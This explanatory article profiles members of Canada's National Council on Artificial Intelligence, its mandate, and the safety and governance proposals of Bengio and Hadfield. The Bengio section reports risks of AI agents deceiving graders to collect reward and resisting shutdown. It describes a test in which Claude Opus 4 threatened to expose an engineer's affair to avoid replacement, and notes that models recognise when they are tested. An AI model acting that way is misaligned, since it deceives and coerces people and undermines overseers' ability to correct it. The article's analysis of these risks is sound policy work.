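# Who sits on Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence, and what the mix of researchers, investors and officials shows

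## What the National Council is and who sits on it

The Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence has 13 members who advise the Canadian government on artificial intelligence (AI). Prime Minister Mark Carney launched it on October 2, 2026. Its members include computer scientists, a law professor, investors, a former banker, a senator and a former national security adviser, and most of them have other jobs. They advise mainly on AI for All, the national AI strategy Carney launched on June 4, 2026. The strategy aims to build trust in AI, expand opportunity for Canadians, and strengthen the country's sovereignty, meaning its control over the AI capabilities it regards as critical.

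Canada does well at AI research but less well at putting the results to work. In his June speech, transcribed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), Carney traced the foundational ideas behind today's systems to three Canadian researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton. Bengio now sits on the council. In *Carney names AI council to advance Canada's AI strategy*, Hislop (2026) reports that the government also sees Canada as among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale, and worries that its researchers and startups might leave and that important parts of its AI industry could fall under foreign control. These concerns help explain much of the council's mandate, which goes beyond judging the dangers of AI, and a good part of its membership, which includes the head of a pension fund.

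### The 13 members

Carney's office announced the council in a news release, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It printed twelve names in alphabetical order and then Patrick Pichette's, with the words "ex officio" beside it. (An ex officio member sits on a body because of another post they hold.) Apart from Thomas Pitfield's title of senator, the office attached no job or affiliation to anyone on the list, so the government did not state there in what capacity it had chosen each person. Reporters filled that in. Riehl (2026), in *Federal government launches new national AI council*, identified the members on the day of the launch, and the Canadian Press, a news agency, added further descriptions on October 5 in BNN Bloomberg's *Carney will play active role in AI advisory council* (2026). In the order of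 the release, the members are:

- Ajay Agrawal, co-founder of the startup programme Creative Destruction Lab and of the investment firm Intrepid Growth Partners
- Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI
- Sanja Fidler, associate professor of computer science at the University of Toronto and former leader of a laboratory at the chip maker Nvidia
- John Graham, president and chief executive of CPP Investments, which invests the money of the Canada Pension Plan
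- Gillian Hadfield, professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University in the United States
- Jordan Jacobs, co-founder of the venture capital firm Radical Ventures
- Eric Lamarre, special adviser at the consulting firm McKinsey
- Valérie Pisano, president and chief executive of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal
- Thomas Pitfield, senator and formerly Carney's principal secretary
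- Jody Thomas, former national security adviser
- Louis Vachon, former head of the National Bank of Canada
- Michelle Zatlyn, co-founder of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare
- Patrick Pichette (ex officio), head of the federal organisation Digital Transformation Canada

Hadfield was on this list from the start. Dino (2026), *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation*, a legal news item of October 6, could suggest that she joined later, because it has a subheading about her joining the new body. But the release lists her between Graham and Jacobs, Riehl included her in the report of October 2, and the government's web page for the release shows no edit after early that afternoon. The French version, Premier ministre du Canada's *Le premier ministre Carney lance le nouveau Conseil national sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), has the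 same 13 names in the same order. Dino's list of members leaves out Graham, so it has only 12 names.

Carney's office did not explain which post gives Pichette his ex officio seat, but it is probably his post at Digital Transformation Canada. Carney announced that organisation on September 3, a month before the council, to improve how Ottawa develops, buys and uses technology. Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google, leads it, as Hislop notes. If so, his successor there would presumably inherit the seat, and the other twelve members would hold theirs in their own right.

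One-line descriptions like those above hide how hard it can be to classify members as researchers or investors. The Canadian Press introduced Fidler as a University of Toronto academic, while Riehl introduced her as a former Nvidia lab leader and linked to news of an AI company she has since launched. Both descriptions are accurate, but they would put her in different categories.

### The mandate

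According to the release from Carney's office, the council advises on the evolution of AI for All, "including accelerating adoption, fostering national champions, and building sovereign AI infrastructure." Adoption means the use of AI across the economy. The government wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from about 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. A national champion is a domestic company that a government helps grow into an international competitor. Sovereign AI infrastructure means data centres, computers and cloud services that a country can control under its own law.

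Safety comes in the second sentence, under which the members are to advise on making AI safer, protecting Canadian democracy, and ensuring that all Canadians prosper from AI.

The order is probably weak evidence of officials' priorities. The same sequence recurs in the French release and on a page about AI advisory bodies from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, but officials can reuse a sentence without reconsidering their priorities. It seems more significant that the notes near the foot of the English release replace trust, the first of the strategy's three aims, with prosperity. Carney's office wrote there that the council's work will support "prosperity, opportunity, and sovereignty." The examples that follow are economic competitiveness, AI adoption, government transformation, talent, research and sovereign infrastructure, and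 they don't include safety.

Safety is also clearly within the council's remit. The release describes the intended participants mostly in broad terms, such as thinkers, builders, entrepreneurs and investors. The only field of expertise it names is "AI safety, governance, and oversight," in which it promises world-leading experts. The French text also links the two halves of the mandate more closely than the English does, saying that the council makes recommendations on the strategy and *également* ("also") on safety. Economic growth still takes up more of the written remit.

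Carney's office also gave the council a role beyond advising on problems and answering ministers' questions. The council is to help generate "new ideas, partnerships, AI-focused missions, and initiatives," connect people in government with people in business, and spot opportunities for coordinated action. This wider role raises the chance of a conflict of interest. An investor who helps design a partnership between Ottawa and AI companies might own part of one of them, and so could gain more from that work than from commenting on the general state of AI.

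### What the council can and cannot do

The council can advise, propose and introduce people to one another, but it cannot set policy. According to the release, "responsible ministers and departments will remain accountable for policy decisions and implementation." Ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do. If the industry minister adopted a council recommendation for a new programme of data centres, the minister, not the council's members, would have to defend it in the House of Commons. The minister could also set the recommendation aside, and no published rule obliges the government to reply to the council or explain why it did not follow the advice.

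A small team in the Privy Council Office supports the council. The Privy Council Office is the central department of public servants that supports the prime minister and cabinet, and is separate from the Prime Minister's Office, where the prime minister's political staff work. *Innovation department's top AI official elevated to new role in Privy Council* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that the Liberals had repeatedly appointed officials to the Privy Council Office to manage policy files that cut across departments, such as clean growth and emergency preparedness. AI became another such file in July 2024, when Mark Schaan moved there from ISED as deputy secretary to the cabinet for artificial intelligence. The new council's location fits this pattern. The government has not disclosed how many people are on the council's support team or whether they work under the post created for Schaan.

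The location changes who hears the advice first. Under ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*, an older council, dating from 2019, advises the minister of innovation, science and industry as well as the government at large. The National Council's title refers to the prime minister, and its staff are in the prime minister's own department, so a recommendation about defence, labour or electricity would not have to go to the industry minister first.

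ISED officials nonetheless say the new council will build on the 2019 council and the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which advises on the risks of AI systems, without replacing either. Some members already overlap, since ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* lists Bengio as that group's chair. It is unclear how the new council and the advisory group will divide work on safety.

### Carney's hand in the agenda

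Three days after the launch, the Prime Minister's Office told the Canadian Press that Carney would "play an active role in setting the council's agenda," with particular attention to areas where departments' mandates overlap. The office said this was because government action has to keep pace with AI. It also promised an "all of government" approach, as BNN Bloomberg reported.

Departments' responsibilities for AI overlap, and a prime minister is better placed than any single minister to settle the problems this causes. A large data centre, for example, is an industrial investment, a heavy new load on an electricity grid and a possible security concern. Different officials handle each of these, and none of them can overrule the others. If the council works on such matters, Carney's presence should make its advice more useful, because he can act on it.

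It also complicates the word "independent," which Carney's office used for the council's advice. Riehl did not endorse the word on launch day, writing that the office "claims" the advice will be independent. Carney named the members, helps to choose their topics, and has placed their support staff in his own department. Pichette runs a government organisation, and Pitfield was until recently Carney's close aide. The other members, most of whom earn their living outside government, can still tell him things he would rather not hear. But the council may give no advice on a topic that stays off the agenda, however candid its members are. The independence that Carney's office has promised is therefore better understood as freedom to say what they think about a topic than as freedom to choose the topics.

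### Gaps in the public record

As of early December 2026, no public record has come to light of a chair for the National Council. Carney's part in the agenda covers some of what a chair would normally do, but his office did not give him that title in its statement. Nor has any of the following surfaced:

- terms of reference, the founding document that would set out the council's rules and reporting lines
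- the length of members' terms
- any pay for members
- dates of meetings, past or planned
- minutes or summaries of meetings

These gaps may not mean much, because the council was two months old, some of the documents may exist without being public, and the press could easily have missed a private first meeting. Still, outsiders had no official text explaining how the council runs, whether its advice will be published, or what members must do when a discussion involves their own investments.

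Ottawa has been more open about a comparable body, the 2019 council. It published that council's terms of reference, and ISED's *Meeting summaries* outlines what members discussed, including the safety of open source AI systems and what Canada's priorities should be as other governments wrote their own AI rules. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*, a page on the temporary group that advised on the strategy before its launch, lists Diane Gutiw as a co-chair of the 2019 council. In early November, ISED's overview of the advisory bodies still directed readers to the 2019 council's membership, terms of reference and meetings, while for the National Council it gave a short description and the October news release.

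Without minutes, the council's influence is hard to observe directly. The remaining evidence is what its members have argued in public, what they stand to gain, and what the government then does.

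## Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield: the members who work on AI safety and governance

Two of the council's 13 members focus their work on the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, researches AI safety, meaning how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend. Gillian Hadfield, a lawyer and economist, works on AI governance, the laws, institutions and oversight that direct how people build and use AI. Bengio has published proposals for a different kind of AI and Hadfield for a different kind of regulator, in enough detail for a government to act on.

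### What Bengio thinks could go wrong

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. *Member biographies*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's page about the 2019 council, describes him as the most cited computer scientist worldwide and still lists him as Mila's scientific director, a post Hugo Larochelle took over in 2025. Hemmadi (2026), in *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council*, gives his current post as scientific director of LawZero, a Montreal non-profit Bengio launched in June 2025.

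Bengio's main worry is agents, AI systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, such as by running code or sending messages, with little human supervision. In a February 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues explained how people could lose control of such a system without anyone intending it. Developers train an agent by rewarding it for results, but the reward only approximates what they want, so the agent may learn to collect it in ways they didn't intend, such as by deceiving the people who grade its work. An agent with almost any goal also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. These tendencies are a nuisance in a weak system, but Bengio thinks they could do permanent damage in one that plans, persuades and hacks better than people do.

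When he launched LawZero, Bengio pointed to early signs of this behaviour. In one test that year, the AI company Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional office, where it read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave it few other options, so the test is better evidence that models can behave this way than that they commonly do.

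Bengio also worries that terrorists could use AI to make weapons, and that a few companies or governments could use the strongest systems to gain power over everyone else.

Bengio is more restrained as chair of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and some 30 countries nominated advisers. The second edition, published in February 2026, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. The report found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. It also noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

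The International AI Safety Report recommends no policies and notes that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Bengio himself takes a much firmer position, and a government that wants only the report's measured findings can read them without appointing him.

### What he asks governments to do

Bengio has signed several open letters warning about unfettered AI development (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). In September 2025 he joined a call for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow. A month later he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly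 supports doing so. In December 2025 he told the Guardian that people must keep the ability to shut AI systems down, and he argued against giving those systems legal rights that might prevent this.

He also cares about who owns the technology. In *AI's Power, Pitfalls and Potential*, a podcast episode from the Canadian bank RBC, he discussed safety together with sovereignty and dependence on other countries' cloud services. He told the German outlet Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten, in *KI-Pionier Bengio*, that Europe could quickly fall behind in the race to build the most powerful models. One plausible reason he worries about this while wanting to ban superintelligence is that countries with no advanced AI of their own would have little say over how others build it. He shares the Carney government's interest in sovereign AI infrastructure, which makes him a more comfortable adviser for it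 than his open letters alone would suggest.

The government has been less forthcoming about the ban. In 2026 a House of Commons committee questioned Mark Schaan, by then an associate deputy minister in the industry department (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, raised a witness's proposal that Canada ban the development of "super AI" on its soil and lay the groundwork for an international treaty. Bengio had signed a call for a similar ban a few months earlier.

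Schaan did not say whether the government would support one. He replied that Bengio sat on an advisory subcommittee on safe AI, that officials had a good relationship with LawZero, and that Bengio had reported that there was no consensus on the future of AI. When Thériault pressed him, he listed forms of international cooperation, including a network of national AI safety institutes and a new agreement with Germany.

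The official answered a question about a ban by mentioning Bengio, who wants one, but didn't address the ban itself. This is only one exchange, and public servants rarely announce new policy to committees. But it shows that a government can cite a well-known adviser without taking his advice, and a minister could cite Bengio's seat on the National Council in the same way.

The seat also gave Ottawa little new access to his advice. The main change in October 2026 was that the prime minister's department would hear from him first. He already advised the industry department on safe AI, and in July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) named him to the advisory board of a joint project with the United Kingdom on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The project offers researchers grants of up to $1.8 million, computing time and introductions to private investors.

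### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio's technical answer to the danger of agents is Scientist AI. LawZero, named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm humanity, is developing the system, which is meant to separate intelligence from goals. A good scientist can work out what opening a valve would do without wanting it open or shut, and Bengio thinks an AI system could be like that all the time. According to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, the system will have neither goals nor a memory.

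In the February 2025 paper the design has two main parts, and the use of it as a check on other systems adds two more steps:

1. A world model studies data and produces theories that could explain it. It keeps many theories at once and gives each a probability, without settling on a favourite.
2. A second component answers questions by consulting all of those theories. Its answers are probabilities, so it can report that it is unsure.
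3. When a separate AI agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm.
4. If that probability is above a limit that people have set, the system blocks the action.

The last two steps also appear in SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In simplified form, the calculation in the third is an average over theories:

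P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

The first term on the right is the probability of a theory given the evidence, and the second is the probability of harm if the theory is true.

Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's computers wants to delete some old files. There are two theories. On the first, which has a probability of 90 per cent, the files are duplicates and deleting them carries a 0.1 per cent chance of harm. On the second, with a probability of 10 per cent, they are the only copies of some patients' records, and the chance of harm is 90 per cent. The average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 9 per cent. If the hospital has set the limit at 1 per cent, the system blocks the deletion. A system that simply trusted the likeliest theory would have put the risk at 0.1 per cent and let the agent go ahead. (The figures are invented.)

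Bengio and his colleagues had proposed an even more careful rule in a 2024 paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The rule takes the most worrying theory that the evidence still leaves plausible and uses it to put an upper bound on the risk. The extra caution means that the system will also block more harmless actions.

One objection to Scientist AI is that companies will keep building agents even if a safe alternative exists, because customers will pay for systems that do the work and hardly anyone wants an AI that only answers questions. Bengio replies that Scientist AI can be useful without replacing agents, by acting as a guardrail on those that other people build. Fortin (2026) reports in *ALL IN 2026* that LawZero also hopes it will contribute to scientific discoveries and to the understanding of AI risks.

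I find this reply (to put it in the terms a sceptic might use) only half an answer.

The guardrail has to understand what the agent is doing, and Bengio told the Guardian in June 2025 that it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero cannot match the many billions of dollars a year that the leading AI companies spend on their models. Bengio planned to start with openly available models, show that the method works on a smaller scale, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version. The guardrail also protects only those who install it, so a company or a criminal could leave it out. A skilled user could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Bengio accepts that technology alone won't solve these problems, which is partly why he also asks for laws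 and treaties.

He has become more hopeful about the technical side. In the interview with Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten, he said he saw a mathematically tangible path to safer AI for the first time. That is still some way from a working guardrail on a frontier model, and in September 2026 LawZero was raising money for the computers and staff it needed to try to build one.

### LawZero's public money

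LawZero began with private donations. It launched with 15 employees and US$30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, until roughly the end of 2026. A Gates Foundation grant later raised the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. The staff grew to around 40. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, executive director Sam Ramadori expected it to reach 100 within a year and well over 300 in the longer run, which donations on the earlier scale would not have paid for.

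In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI that identified LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The two governments announced the funding on September 16 at the ALL IN conference in Montreal.

Riehl wrote that LawZero had "secured" $300 million, but LawZero (2026) described the sum in its release as a commitment of *up to* C$300 million. No official figure for Canada's share is known, nor are the conditions or the payment schedule, so it would be wrong to assume an even split or to count the whole amount as Canadian spending on AI safety. The full sum would still be roughly six times everything LawZero was known to have raised from donors.

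LawZero will spend part of the money on computing. It plans to set up dedicated infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, and to open an office in Berlin. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, presented the investment as a way to strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity" and make AI safer. In November, *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026), from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, similarly summarised his meetings in Berlin as advancing AI sovereignty and cooperation with European partners. The grant is evidence that Ottawa will pay for safety research, at least when the research also builds computing capacity at home, but it is weaker evidence that Ottawa would accept safety measures that burden the AI industry.

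Carney named Bengio to the council sixteen days after the announcement. About eight months earlier, the government had said it would back LawZero, so his seat cannot explain that original decision. How the money might affect his advice is a more interesting question.

Bengio has no shares in LawZero to sell, because a non-profit has no owners, so his position is quite different from that of a member who has invested in AI companies. But he could still have a conflict of interest, because his research programme, his colleagues' jobs and his standing all depend to some extent on LawZero's budget. The council's mandate includes sovereign AI infrastructure, which LawZero is about to start using. If he recommends more public money for safety research or for Canadian data centres, he may well be right, but his own institute may also benefit.

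A subtler risk is that he will hold back criticism. LawZero has said that it is a non-profit so that it can be "insulated from market and government pressures", but two governments have now promised it far more than any donor is known to have given. If some of that money depends on later decisions in Ottawa, Bengio might hesitate to criticize a weak AI law in public.

His record counts against this. He signed the calls for red lines and for a ban on superintelligence when LawZero was a young organisation that would soon need more money, and neither demand was government policy. He could also find other donors more easily than almost anyone in his field. The worry is probably small in his case, but outsiders can't judge it properly until the government publishes the terms. It could easily do so, and Bengio could stay out of any council discussion of LawZero's funding.

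### Hadfield's regulatory markets

Hadfield's background is in law and economics. She holds a post at Johns Hopkins and was the first director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society at the University of Toronto. According to Dino, she was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and is now a part-time visiting researcher at Google. A strict AI law would apply to both companies, so her links with them should be disclosed as openly as Bengio's links with Ottawa.

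Her best-known proposal is for regulatory markets, which she developed with Jack Clark. Clark was OpenAI's policy director when they published *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* in 2019, and had co-founded Anthropic by the time they published *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* in 2023. They start from the problem that governments have the authority to regulate AI but lack the technical knowledge to write good rules, and can't revise those rules as fast as the technology changes. AI companies have the knowledge, but they are unelected and have obvious reasons to go easy on themselves.

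Hadfield and Clark propose splitting regulation between the government and private regulators. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses companies or non-profits as regulators if they show that their methods will achieve those results. Each AI company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulator writes the detailed requirements and checks that its clients follow them. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or cancel their licences.

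Companies could choose their regulator, which makes this a market. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and less burdensome ways of reaching the required result, and could hire engineers at salaries a ministry can't pay. Several countries could license the same regulator, so a company wouldn't have to deal with a different system in each one. Shared licensing might suit Canada, which is too small a market to expect every foreign AI developer to adapt to Canadian rules.

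Hadfield and Clark applied the idea to commercial drones in the 2019 paper. Drones that use AI to interpret camera images are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters what the camera sees, perhaps with a patterned sticker, so that the AI misreads it. The scheme might work as follows, with some details invented.

Ottawa decides that attacks of this kind may cause no more than one crash per 100,000 flights. It licenses two regulators. The first makes its clients test every software update against a library of known attacks, and the second makes its clients fit a sensor that can check the camera without using AI. A delivery company chooses the second regulator because the sensor costs less than constant testing. After a year, government auditors count the crashes and carry out some attacks of their own. They find that the second regulator's clients have had three crashes per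 100,000 flights. The government suspends that regulator's licence, and the delivery company has to move to the first regulator until the second has fixed its method.

Officials, including legislators, needed to know what they wanted and how to measure it, but not how to defend a camera against a sticker.

### Would private regulators compete to be lenient?

The delivery company might also have chosen the second regulator because it asked fewer awkward questions. A regulator depends on its clients' fees, so it has a reason to please them if they can leave. Credit rating agencies are the standard cautionary example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the safety of the banks' own mortgage investments, and could take their business elsewhere. The agencies gave top ratings to many investments that then collapsed.

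Hadfield's answer relies on the government's audits. A regulator that attracts clients by being lenient will have clients who miss the required results, and if the government notices, the regulator loses its licence and all its clients. Regulators should then compete only by using methods that work. The rating agencies faced no comparable threat, because officials did not set a required level of accuracy and take business away from agencies that missed it.

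The answer is sound but incomplete, because the scheme's success depends on how the government pays and punishes regulators. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, tests regulatory markets in a mathematical model in which companies and regulators copy the strategies that have worked best. They first had the government reward regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour. This worked badly, since companies adjusted their conduct to how closely regulators were looking, and regulators then had less to gain from improving their methods. They recommended paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they missed something they should have caught. They warned that a government could easily choose the wrong incentives. No country has tested this in practice, but the model suggests that the objection is about design, and that a careless version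 of Hadfield's scheme could fail in the way critics expect.

Two further difficulties matter more for the most advanced AI than for drones. Few companies build such AI, so a private regulator might have only three or four large clients and would depend heavily on keeping each one. A government might also be reluctant to close a regulator that half the industry relied on.

The second difficulty is measurement. Drones fly often and crash occasionally, so auditors soon have enough data to tell a good regulator from a bad one. The disasters that worry Bengio have no such record. If an AI system escaped human control once, a government could not wait for a second case before cancelling a regulator's licence. It would have to set requirements for something it can measure in advance, such as safety test results, but the International AI Safety Report found that models increasingly recognise when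 they are being tested. Hadfield's market could still help by paying people to invent better tests. But officials would be much less sure of those tests than of crash counts, and a lenient regulator could go unnoticed for a long time.

### What each would want from Ottawa

The launch release from Carney's office quoted only Carney, so it doesn't show what Bengio or Hadfield hopes to achieve on the council. Their earlier work is a better guide. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, they and more than 20 others called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. Bengio and Hadfield broadly agree, then, that voluntary promises are not enough.

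Bengio would probably press for more safety research, the computing power to do it, and an alliance of countries willing to agree on red lines. He has also been willing to accept imperfect legislation. In 2024 he urged members of Parliament to pass the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a federal bill that later lapsed. Hadfield would be more likely to ask which institutions Canada lacks. In 2023 she, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that governments keep a national registry of large AI models, so that officials at least know which systems exist and who is responsible for them. A registry is cheap and commits a government to little, so it is one of the easier safety measures for this council to recommend.

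They are most likely to disagree about markets. Bengio set up LawZero as a non-profit because he thinks commercial pressure compromises safety. Hadfield wants to use commercial pressure by making safety something that companies can earn money from supplying. An investor on the council would find her approach much more familiar, and might support it for reasons she doesn't share, such as the prospect of lighter rules or a new industry to invest in. In that case, the audits would deserve the most attention, because they cost public money and the regulators' honesty depends on them.

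They might also differ over a ban on superintelligence, which would stop companies from building it whatever precautions they took. Under a regulatory market, companies can usually go ahead if they achieve the required results. A government could combine the two by banning some systems and leaving the rest to licensed regulators, but Ottawa would have to decide which systems to ban, and Bengio would presumably ban more of them than Hadfield would.

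Hadfield's work also helps to fill a gap in Bengio's proposal. Scientist AI is supposed to estimate the probability that an action is harmful, and somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. In the hospital example, a limit of 1 per cent blocked the deletion and a limit of 10 per cent would have allowed it, and there is no mathematical way to choose between them. Much of Hadfield's research concerns how societies settle such questions through courts, customs and institutions, and how AI systems could learn to respect the answers. She and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell have compared the instructions people give an AI to a contract, which can never cover every case and works only because a wider legal and social system fills in what it leaves out.

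The proposals could fit together. A licensed regulator might require its clients to run a guardrail like Scientist AI, with a risk limit that Parliament had approved. LawZero would then have a product that companies were legally required to use, and Bengio would have a considerably larger stake in the council's advice than he does today.

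## Sanja Fidler, Ajay Agrawal and Valérie Pisano: researchers and research leaders who run organisations

Three more members come from the world of AI research and run organisations that federal decisions could help. Sanja Fidler is a computer scientist with a startup, and Ajay Agrawal is an economist with an investment firm. Valérie Pisano, who is not a scientist, manages the research institute Mila. Fidler and Agrawal could make a good deal of money if their ventures succeed. Mila is a non-profit, like LawZero, but it gets part of its budget from Ottawa and has been negotiating for more.

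### How Fidler's world models train robots

Fidler joined the University of Toronto in 2014 and was a founding member of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the city. In 2018 she also became the first hire at Nvidia's Canadian research lab, which she led for eight years. She left in August 2026 to run Veeda AI, which she founded with two Nvidia colleagues, Huan Ling and Zan Gojcic, as Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Star researcher Sanja Fidler raises over US$90M for world model startup*.

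Veeda builds world models for robots and other machines that move through physical space. BetaKit's *Former Nvidia lab leader Sanja Fidler launches Veeda AI* describes a world model as an AI model with an internal simulation of the real world, based on data about space, movement and physical behaviour. Bengio uses the same term for the part of Scientist AI that weighs competing theories. Veeda's models have the narrower job of predicting what a robot's sensors will show after it acts.

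Robots need virtual worlds because they have little data to learn from. Language models trained on vast quantities of online text, but no equivalent collection exists for tasks like opening doors and handling objects, according to IntelliNews' *Slovenian-led Veeda AI raises $90mn to build virtual worlds for robots*. A robot could collect data by trial and error, but this would be slow and the robot would break things. Fidler has compared Veeda's technology, which lets robots make mistakes without consequences, to the virtual world in *The Matrix*.

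Radical Ventures, one of Veeda's investors, describes a system that takes in sensor data and a robot's actions, and produces the resulting state of the world together with an automatic score. Training a robot to pick up a cup might go like this:

1. The world model generates a scene, with a cup near the edge of a table.
2. The robot's control program chooses an action, such as closing the gripper.
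3. The world model predicts what happens next, including what the cameras would see if the cup slipped.
4. The system scores the result.
5. The control program adjusts itself to score better and tries again, perhaps millions of times, before anyone loads it onto a real robot.

The simulation has to be very accurate for this to work, because small errors accumulate. If it predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, a 100-step task has only about a 37 per cent chance of running without a mistake (0.99^100). The control program may also learn to exploit a flaw in the simulation, such as a cup that sticks to the gripper. Bengio's concern about rewards that only approximate what people want applies here too, although a clumsy kitchen robot is much less dangerous than the systems he has in mind.

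Fidler has taken at least one public position that bears on safety. When she launched Veeda, she said it is neither safe nor economical for physical AI to improve by trial and error in real life. This is an engineer's view of where machines should make their mistakes, and someone who holds it could support or oppose Bengio's red lines.

### What Veeda could want from government

Veeda has raised over US$90 million in one of the three largest seed rounds (a startup's first substantial fundraising) in Canadian history. Radical Ventures and the Californian firm Khosla Ventures co-led the round. Hemmadi found in corporate filings that Veeda issued 60.6 million shares at US$1 each in late July and added a partner from each firm to its board the same day. Jordan Jacobs, Radical's co-founder, also sits on the National Council, so two of the council's 13 members would presumably gain if Veeda did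 well.

Veeda's money may not last long, because world models need a lot of computing power and data. The company has been hiring people to prepare its data and manage its clusters of chips. Nvidia trained its world model, Cosmos 3, on nearly a billion images and 400 million videos, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026). Waabi, a Toronto company that develops world models for self-driving vehicles, raised US$750 million in January 2026, about eight times as much as Veeda.

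Veeda would benefit from cheap access to Canadian data centres, and sovereign AI infrastructure is part of the council's mandate. The company could also use help recruiting scientists, and public bodies such as hospitals might eventually buy robots trained with its software. Ottawa already supports Fidler's academic work through a research chair under the federal AI strategy. But the accounts of Veeda's launch mention only private investors, and nothing in them suggests that she has asked the government to support the company.

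Fidler's expertise is hard to separate from her commercial interest because both concern the same things. Suppose Ottawa asked the council whether a manufacturer could prove that a robot is safe by testing it in simulation. Fidler would know better than any other member where simulations fail. But if the answer were yes, manufacturers would need good simulations, which Veeda hopes to sell. The government should ask her, but it would also want the opinion of a robotics researcher with no company of their own.

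### Agrawal's argument that AI makes prediction cheap

Agrawal is best known for an economic account of AI he developed with Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, two other economists at the University of Toronto. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), they argued that AI is best understood as a fall in the price of prediction. They define prediction as using information you have to produce information you don't have, which covers much more than forecasting. For example, a system that finds a tumour in a scan is predicting what a good radiologist would see.

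When something becomes cheap, people use more of it and find new uses for it. Computers made arithmetic cheap, and photography eventually came to rely on arithmetic instead of chemistry. Cheaper machine prediction lowers the value of human prediction, which it competes with, and raises the value of whatever people use alongside prediction, especially data and judgement (deciding how much each possible outcome matters).

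A bank's decision to block a suspicious card payment shows the difference. Let *p* be the probability that the payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the bank lets a fraud through, and *C* the cost of offending an honest customer. The bank should block the payment if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

The AI estimates *p*, the probability that a payment is fraudulent, but someone at the bank has to set *C*, the cost of offending a customer, which depends on how much the bank values its customers' goodwill. If a fraud would cost $500 and an offended customer $20, the bank should block any payment with more than about a 4 per cent chance of being fraudulent. If an offended customer costs $100, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. A more accurate AI would improve the estimate of *p* but would not settle either cost.

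One objection is that AI systems now do much more than predict. Agents write and run software, and make many small choices that look like judgement. Agrawal and his colleagues partly anticipated this, accepting that a machine that observes enough human decisions could learn to predict human judgement too. Somebody still has to decide what the agent is for, but that may leave people with a smaller and more concentrated role than the bank example suggests.

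### What follows for adoption

Canadian businesses have been slow to adopt AI, even though it has made prediction cheap. In *Power and Prediction* (2022), the same three economists compared AI with electricity. Factory owners at first simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and saved a little on fuel. The large gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the whole factory. Agrawal and his colleagues think firms face a similar choice with AI. A firm can add it to one task, which is easy but brings little benefit, or it can redesign how its decisions fit together, which is expensive and often meets resistance from people who would lose power.

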